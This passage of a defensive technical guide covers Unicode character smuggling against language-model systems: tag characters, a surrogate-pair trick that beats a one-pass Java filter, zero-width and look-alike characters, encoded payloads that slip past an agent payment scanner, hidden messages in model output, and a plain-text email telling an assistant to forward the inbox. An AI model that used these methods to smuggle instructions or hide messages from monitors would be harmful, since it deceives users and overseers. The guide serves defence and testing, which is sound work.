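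NFKC also turns superscripts into ordinary characters. An application that needs superscripts, such as one that answers maths questions, can give the model an NFC version and run the filter on both that version and an NFKC copy, blocking the text if either fails. The filter can check any number of other versions, provided that it also checks the one the model receives. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses between the stages of language-model systems, recommends a similar check that compares the raw text with the cleaned text and raises an alert if cleaning removed any control or format characters.

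### Why one pass can fail

AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes a Java function that deletes the tag characters from a text in a single pass. Java stores text as UTF-16, so each tag character is a surrogate pair, and an attacker can put one pair inside another.

| Stage | UTF-16 units | How Java interprets them |
|---|---|---|
| Input | DB40, DB40, DC01, DC01 | an unpaired half, the tag character U+E0001, an unpaired half |
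| After one pass | DB40, DC01 | the tag character U+E0001 |

The function deletes the tag character in the middle and keeps the two halves around it. The halves are now next to each other and form the character that the function was supposed to remove.

AWS's corrected version repeats the deletion until the text stops changing, and it also deletes unpaired surrogates. Deleting the unpaired surrogates would be enough here, because it leaves nothing to recombine. Strict decoding at the start of the sequence has the same effect, provided the program also checks text after interpreting JSON escape codes. Python does not combine unpaired surrogates, but AWS deletes them there too, because some models can combine neighbouring ones.

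The corrected Java code has a different fault. It tests for surrogates using only the last 16 bits of each code point, so it also deletes valid characters whose last 16 bits fall in the surrogate range. These include 2,048 Chinese characters, from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF. Testing with attack strings alone would not reveal this fault.

Text encoded in several layers also needs repeated passes. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tests a scanner that protects AI agents when they make payments. The scanner caught look-alikes, zero-width characters and fullwidth letters, but it missed instructions written in Base64 or in the percent-encoding used in web addresses, because it did not decode them. The paper recommends decoding until nothing changes and scanning again at every level. Developers should also limit the number of levels, because an attacker could otherwise tie up the scanner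 with deeply nested text.

### Removing, rejecting or flagging

Removing hidden characters causes the least trouble for honest users, who often don't know that text they copied contains them. But removing them silently destroys evidence. For example, tag characters in the middle of English words were a strong sign of the phishing campaign that Microsoft found. *Unvalidated Trust* therefore recommends logging every code point that cleaning drops or changes, and requiring approval if risky ones appear near program code or database queries.

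Rejecting text is safer than cleaning it for user names, file paths and commands, where a small change can point to a different account or file. The user can type the name again. For prompts, AWS suggests a blocking rule in its Bedrock Guardrails product, which can detect or block text but not clean it. Developers should test this rule before relying on it, because the five surrogate pairs AWS gives as examples of tag characters all encode variation selectors.

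Flagging suits text that has a legitimate reason to be unusual. In the Unicode security standard, Hadley and Pournader apply this to email addresses. If an address fails their checks, a provider can refuse to register it or allow an appeal, a program can decline to turn it into a link, and a mail reader can mark it with a wavy underline. The checks require the part before the @ sign to be in NFKC and contain no bidirectional controls. The display name can mix scripts and include emoji, but it can't have more than four combining marks in a row.

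### Allowed and forbidden characters

A list of forbidden characters covers only the ones its author thought of. Even a careful author can miss some because, as Li and colleagues warn, whether a character is invisible can depend on the program that displays it.

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) measured what a short list misses by attacking Laya, an open model that reads a text and chooses one of several labelled options. Software may act on that choice without anyone checking it. Twelve Unicode tricks, including soft hyphens, variation selectors and fullwidth letters, made a fine-tuned version of Laya fail on an average of 34.9% of the texts it had previously answered correctly.

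| Cleaning | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| None | 34.9% |
| Zero-width spaces and Cyrillic look-alikes only | 23.7% |
| NFKC, all control and format characters, variation selectors, accents, Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes | 1.5% |

Neither cleaner noticeably changed the model's accuracy on unaltered text. The comparison somewhat favors the wider cleaner, whose designers already knew which tricks they would test. Even so, it shows the advantage of removing whole classes of characters instead of a few known examples.

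For names, a list of allowed characters is better still. Unicode publishes one, and Hadley and Pournader combine it with a service's own rules. If *C* is the set of characters that a service supports, it should accept

*C*′ = (*C* ∩ Allowed) ∪ Exceptions,

where the exceptions might be a hyphen or a full stop. Such a list would be too strict for ordinary prose, which contains emoji, mathematical symbols and rare letters. A cleaner for prose can instead remove every invisible character except in places where the writing needs it.

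Broad removal of zero-width characters would break emoji and Indian scripts, so Graves suggests targeting the patterns that known hiding schemes produce. However, an attacker can invent a new scheme more easily than a filter's author can list them all. Rules about where a character may appear avoid breaking legitimate text without having to recognize the scheme.

### What deletion costs, and narrower rules

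| Text | What happens if a program deletes the invisible character |
|---|---|
| Persian word for "a letter" | it becomes "names of" |
| Malayalam word for "eyewitness" | the spelling becomes incorrect |
| "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala | the letters of "Sri" take an unacceptable form |
| Emoji of a woman at a computer | it becomes a woman and a laptop |
| Flag of England | it becomes a plain black flag |

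The first three examples come from Hadley and Pournader, who give rules for keeping joiners in names. The rules depend on whether letters normally join and on the virama, a sign in Indian scripts that removes the vowel built into a consonant. Two consonants linked by a virama often merge into a single shape called a conjunct.

| Character | Where to keep it |
|---|---|
| Zero-width non-joiner | between two letters that would otherwise join, as in Persian |
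| Zero-width non-joiner | between a virama and the next letter, as in Malayalam |
| Zero-width joiner | after a consonant and virama, unless a vowel sign follows, as in Sinhala |

These rules would keep all three words intact. They would also remove either joiner from the middle of "funding", because Latin letters don't join this way and have no virama. Joiners are rare, so the checks take little time.

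Emoji need separate rules because the standard's rules are for names. A text cleaner can keep zero-width joiners inside emoji sequences that Unicode lists, and tag characters only in the complete flag sequences for England, Scotland and Wales. It can keep a single variation selector after a character if Unicode defines that variant, which removes all but at most the first selector in a long run.

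Tamil needs a joiner in only one case, so in most places where the general rules allow one, it makes no visible difference. An attacker could still insert joiners in those places to change a word's code points without changing how it looks. Hadley and Pournader suggest stricter rules for scripts like Tamil.

### How large the look-alike table should be

Shill and Nandi tested whether cleaning text could restore detectors of machine-written text. Deleting zero-width characters and then applying their other cleaning steps restored 97% of the affected documents byte for byte. One detector wrongly flagged 98.5% of human texts containing zero-width characters before cleaning and 1.0% afterward. Each step repaired only one kind of change, so they needed every step.

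For look-alikes, they replaced letters in the text itself and compared two tables. One had 47 pairs, mostly Cyrillic and Greek, and the other was Unicode's full table, which has 1,861 entries that map to ASCII.

| | 47 pairs | Full table |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes removed | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered documents changed | 3% | 15% |
| Detectors that wrongly flagged more unaltered human texts | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

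The full table removed more look-alikes but did not restore detection any better. It merges characters that are distinct in ordinary text, so a look-alike of the capital I, for example, becomes a lowercase l. The small table lacked one Cyrillic letter that resembles a capital I, so it exactly restored only 31% of the documents with look-alikes.

A program can avoid this choice by using each table for a different job. The full table suits skeletons, which nobody reads. A small table is safer for rewriting text, especially if the program applies it only to words that mix Latin with another script, which leaves ordinary Russian words unchanged.

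Cleaning also helped a Polish safety classifier in *Baszta* (2026). Six kinds of alteration changed 8.7% of its decisions on 520 prompts, and a cleaning step reduced this to 3.0%. After cleaning, look-alike characters no longer changed any decisions. The developers designed the cleaner to undo their own alterations, so it might do less well against someone else's.

### Cleaning the training data can backfire

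Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DeBERTa-ConPara* that cleaning a classifier's training texts in the same way as the texts it will later check can remove the examples from which it learns to handle altered text.

The training data for one detector of machine-written text consisted of about 1.5 million texts, a third of them from RAID, a dataset that includes altered copies of the same documents. Normalization turned the copies with look-alike characters, zero-width spaces or extra spaces back into the originals, and the deduplication program then discarded them. In a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, 1,223 remained, a loss of 35.4%.

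The researchers trained models on raw and normalized texts, then tested each with and without normalization on 672,000 RAID texts whose labels they could not see. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that each version caught while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written ones.

| Training texts | Texts being checked | Caught, all versions | Caught, unaltered only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | raw | 79.5% | 95.3% |
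| Raw | raw | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| Normalized | normalized | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| Raw | normalized | 96.6% | 97.0% |

The worst result came from normalizing the training texts but not the texts being checked. That model caught 11.1% of texts with look-alikes and 1.1% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these figures to 85.8% and 73.8%, and normalizing the checked texts as well raised both to 97.0%. Normalization made little difference to the other ten categories in RAID.

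The results therefore strongly support normalizing the texts being checked. The evidence against normalizing the training texts is weaker if the system cleans its input later anyway, because the last two rows differ by only 2.1 points. Each figure comes from one training run, and three runs of a single setup differed by up to 10.7 points. However, raw training texts also did better in the study's other three comparisons, by between 7 and 18 points. Part of the gap may be because the models trained on normalized text had fewer examples. The simplest precaution is to keep the altered copies in the training data.

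All the texts were in English, and the cleaning removed accents. Mady and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in other scripts.

### Training on altered text or changing the tokenizer

Training on raw data protected Mady's detector considerably, but Khan and P gained much less from training on altered text. They added 761 examples with typing errors, random capitals, Cyrillic letters and zero-width spaces. A model trained on unaltered copies lost 34.7% of its right answers to the twelve Unicode tricks, and the model trained on the altered examples lost 3.7 percentage points less. It improved by only 5.8 points even on the kinds of alteration in the added examples.

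The studies' results probably differ because RAID supplied far more altered examples and the detector was tested on the same kinds of alteration it was trained on. Training can therefore be a useful second defence against those kinds of alteration, while cleaning can remove a whole class of characters, including ones that appeared in no training example.

A different tokenizer can also make a model more robust. Altıntaş and colleagues found that the byte-based ByT5 and an unusual tokenizer called TokenMonster generally handled altered text better than standard tokenizers. However, ByT5 needs more tokens to represent the same text. In their experiment, 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5 and 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's tokenizer. Newer designs may reduce the extra computation this requires. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) cites the Byte Latent Transformer, a byte-based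 model that matched Llama 3 while using half the computation to generate text.

Even ByT5, which reads raw bytes, lost about half its accuracy on styled letters, so byte-level models still need cleaned text. Developers also can't simply swap a trained model's tokenizer, because the model was trained on that tokenizer's tokens.

Graves considers filtering in the tokenizer the most robust defence, because the model then never receives the hidden text. This filtering would protect every application built on that model. But a guardrail with a different tokenizer could still examine text that differs from what the model receives. *Unvalidated Trust* therefore recommends testing whether the guardrail and the model treat zero-width characters, bidirectional controls and look-alikes in the same way.

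### Tool results, retrieved documents and file names

An application should clean every piece of text when adding it to the model's input, not only what the user types. An assistant may fetch a web page, open a file or receive search results long after the user's message was checked. Even text from the company's own tools needs cleaning, because those tools may pass on text written by outsiders.

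If a model uses a code-running tool to decode a hidden message, the output is in plain letters, so character cleaning does not catch it. Graves suggests flagging code that decodes invisible characters. This check would sometimes flag code from honest programmers working with Unicode, so it is better suited to asking for approval than to blocking automatically.

Retrieval systems usually split documents into passages and store them in an index. Developers should clean the text before splitting it, because a split can separate a letter from its accent or break up an emoji. They also need to clean queries and stored passages in the same way, or a cleaned query may fail to find an altered word in the passages. If they change the cleaning rules, they have to rebuild the index.

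A program should open a file by its original name and show the model and the user a cleaned or escaped copy of that name. Two files can have the same name after cleaning, so using the cleaned name might open the wrong one.

### Model output and logs

A model's answer can carry hidden text out of a system, as in the Microsoft 365 Copilot attack, which used links. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) used zero-width characters to hide short messages in 104 answers from two open models. Their cleaner stopped all 104 messages by removing the four characters they had used and everything else in Unicode's format category. It could still have let through a message hidden in variation selectors, which belong to a different category, and it had no effect on messages hidden in the choice of ordinary words.

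Output also needs strict decoding because models that work with bytes can produce invalid UTF-8, as Firestone and colleagues proved. Developers can prevent this with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would make the text invalid. *Beyond Perplexity* points out that this corrects only the encoding, so the model may still produce valid text with the wrong characters.

If the output is program code or a database query, *Unvalidated Trust* recommends displaying invisible characters as escape codes and asking the user to confirm them. The user can then see everything that will run.

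Logs should use escape codes as well. An investigator who opens a log of raw text may see nothing unusual in a message that contained a hidden instruction. An assistant that is later asked to summarize the log could also follow that instruction. A useful log entry includes the original text in escaped form, the cleaned text, the code points removed and the version of the cleaning rules.

### Testing a pipeline

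Developers can test much of a cleaning program without a language model. If *clean*(*x*) is the cleaned version of a text *x*, and *a*(*x*) is a version with a known alteration, these statements should hold:

- *clean*(*clean*(*x*)) = *clean*(*x*), so a second pass changes nothing.
- *clean*(*a*(*x*)) = *clean*(*x*), so the alteration disappears. For look-alikes, the skeletons should match if the program doesn't rewrite letters.
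- The filter and the model receive the same bytes.
- Samples of Persian, Malayalam, Sinhala and emoji keep the invisible characters they need.

The complete system needs a separate test. garak, a program that tests language models for security weaknesses, has a probe based on *Bad Characters*. It applies all four classes of change from that paper to harmful requests in English and checks whether the model still refuses them. By default it allows only one change per request and considers up to 24 positions for it, which makes the test mild. In Khan and P's experiment, inserting a zero-width space after every character reduced the model's correct answers by 72%, so testers should also try many changes at once.

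A model's failure to refuse doesn't show which step of the pipeline went wrong or whether the answer was harmful. Testers should therefore record the filter's decision and the model's answer separately, and run the unaltered requests for comparison. They should also test harmless texts altered in the same ways.

| Test texts | Error to count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, unaltered | text passes | false negatives before any attack |
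| Harmful, altered | text passes | false negatives under attack |
| Harmless, unaltered | filter blocks the text | false positives in ordinary use |
| Harmless, altered | filter blocks the text | false positives caused by unusual characters |

The false-negative rate is the share of harmful texts that pass, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that are blocked. Developers should also record how many harmless texts the cleaner changes, since neither rate includes this damage.

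An overall rate can hide serious problems, so each rate needs a breakdown by type of alteration and by language. Khan and P set several alarms to go off on 5% of ordinary texts. The same settings gave false alarms on 8% to 18% of a new set of labels and texts in other languages. The payment scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* flagged harmless Hebrew-language policies because they matched a pattern for commands.

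The final test should include alterations the developers haven't seen, because a cleaner nearly always handles the tricks its developers had in mind. The test also needs a large enough sample. Even if none of 300 altered texts gets past the cleaner, the true failure rate could still be about 1%.

Average success rates can also understate the danger an attacker poses. With the narrower cleaner in place, attack strings in Khan and P's test succeeded 18.3% of the time on average. When an attacker could try 34 strings on each text and keep the best one, the rate rose to 84.2%. Most of the strings that worked were ordinary sentences.

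### Instructions in plain text

A character cleaner will not change an email that openly tells an assistant to ignore its user and forward the inbox, because every character in it is normal. The filter and the model receive the same words.

Khan and P's wider cleaner also deleted sentences that resembled instructions to the model. This reduced the success rate of sentences naming the attacker's chosen answer from 36.8% to 15.5%, while the same cleaner cut the damage from Unicode tricks to 1.5%. Invisible characters are easier to filter because Unicode contains a limited number of them, whereas an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

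Training worked better against these sentences than against altered characters. After Khan and P added examples of several kinds of attack to the training data, new wordings succeeded 3.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% against a model trained on unaltered copies. But an attacker who could choose the best of many strings for each text still succeeded 58% of the time.
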